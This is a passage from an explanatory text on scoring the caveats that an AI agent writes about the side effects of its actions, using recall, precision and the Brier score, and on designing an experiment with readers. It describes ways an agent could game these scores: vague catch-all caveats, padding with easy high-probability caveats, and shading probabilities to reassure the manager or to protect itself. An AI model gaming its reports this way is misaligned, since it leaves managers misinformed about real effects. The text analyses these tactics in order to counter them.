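The colleague's nightly script lowers recall even though the agent had no hint of it. If the script is one of the six effects and no caveat matched it, recall is 4/6, or about 67%, with the script counted and 4/5, or 80%, without it. The company can use the 67% to judge the record, because the reader needed to know about the spreadsheet, and the 80% to judge the agent, because counting the script against it would be unfair.

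#### Why "anything may have happened" scores perfectly

A record can score 100% on both recall and precision even if the manager learns nothing from its caveats. Suppose its only caveat is "Anything may have happened." This matches all six hidden effects, so recall is 100%, and it is correct, so precision is also 100%.

Each caveat should name an object, an effect and a period, and a later finding should count as a match only if it fits all three. One such caveat is "Programs that bill by due date may have issued invoices for these 12 tasks between Monday at 10:15 and Tuesday at 09:00."

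| Later finding | Match? |
|---|---|
| The billing program issued three invoices for the tasks on Monday night. | Yes |
| The billing program issued an invoice for task 7 on Thursday. | No, because it was outside the period |
| The billing program sent a customer a reminder on Monday night. | No, because it was a different effect |
| A purchasing program ordered parts on Monday night. | No, because it was a different object |

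A writer could still fill in all three parts vaguely, as in "Any system may have changed in any way this year." One safeguard is to reject any caveat that nobody could realistically rule out. That example would fail because nobody can check every system for every change, but a caveat about the billing programs connected to the tracker would pass because an administrator can check all of them.

Another way to score a caveat is to count the separate possibilities it covers. In the earlier example with 20 programs and 12 tasks, "some program may have received some date" covers 240 possibilities, of which 24 were real. Counted this way, its precision is 10% rather than 100%.

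The people who match caveats to effects should set their rules in advance and not know which agent wrote each record. Otherwise, they may stretch a vague caveat to fit an effect they already know about.

### The Brier score for probabilities

Precision counts a caveat with a 5% probability the same as one with a 95% probability. The Brier score, which originated in weather forecasting, takes the probability into account. It is the average, across all caveats, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the effect happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

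| Possible effect | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The billing program issued invoices. | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| A supplier changed a visit. | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Tom received a notification. | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The shared calendar moved a meeting. | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The average is 0.55 / 4, or about 0.14. Giving every effect a 50% chance would score 0.25.

An agent gets its best expected score by giving its real estimate. If it thinks the chance of invoices is 30% and writes 30%, its expected score is

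0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

If it writes 0% to reassure the manager, or 60% to protect itself, the expected score worsens to 0.30 in either case.

The score can still mislead because it covers only the caveats that the agent chose to write. If the agent added ten caveats such as "The mail server stored a copy (99%)" and all ten proved right, its average would improve from 0.14 to 0.04 without helping the manager. Companies should therefore compare agents on the same set of questions.

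Reviewers should also fully check a random sample of caveats. If they investigate only after a complaint, most of the settled caveats will be ones where something went wrong, and an agent that always gives high probabilities will seem better than it is.

### An experiment with readers

These scores measure only the record, and a manager can miss an accurate caveat. An experiment could use the three versions of the tracker record described earlier (silent, 240-line and selective) to test whether readers find the hidden effects.

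The researchers would recruit people who manage projects and randomly assign each to one version. Each participant would handle 20 schedule changes over two weeks, to give habituation time to develop. For each change, they would decide whether to move the dates back. They could first send questions to a simulated administrator, finance team or colleague, who would take a few minutes to reply.

The researchers would plant the hidden effects, so they would know the right answers:

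- In four cases, the billing program has issued invoices, including two in the second week.
- In two cases, a nightly script has copied the dates, and the record doesn't mention the script.
- In four cases, the tracker is an isolated copy with no connections, and every version of the record states this.
- In the other ten, programs could be connected, but nothing important has happened.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
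|---|---|
| Hidden effects found | The share of planted effects that a participant identifies before deciding |
| Time spent | Minutes until the decision, including waiting for replies |
| False assurance | How often a participant wrongly answers "no" to "Could this change have affected anything the record doesn't list?" |
| Unnecessary checks | Questions about effects that didn't happen and that the record gave no reason to suspect |

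The question about false assurance should come after the decision, because asking it earlier would prompt people to look for gaps. Without the isolated cases, where "no" is the right answer, somebody who distrusted every record would get a perfect score.

Readers may find more effects with a longer record but take more time to read it. Suppose readers of the selective version find 60% of the billing effects in 5 minutes, and readers of the long version find 70% in 25. If each effect found saves $4,000, the extra 10 percentage points are worth $400 per change that has a billing effect, far more than 20 minutes of a manager's time. If only one change in 100 has such an effect, the gain averages $4 per change, and the shorter record is better. The result should therefore include how common the effects were.

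The experiment could also test corrections. After some decisions, half the participants would receive a dated correction to the record, and the other half would find the record changed without notice. The researchers could then compare how many in each group reconsidered their decisions.

For a rough idea of the sample size, suppose the selective version raises the share of people who find the invoices in a given case from 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

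7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² = 94 people

Three groups would need about 280 people, compared with the 12 who tested the linked checklist for web agents. Giving each person several cases could reduce the number, but only somewhat, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

Participants who know the study is about hidden effects will look harder for them than managers normally would. The researchers could describe it as a study of project scheduling and explain the full purpose afterwards.
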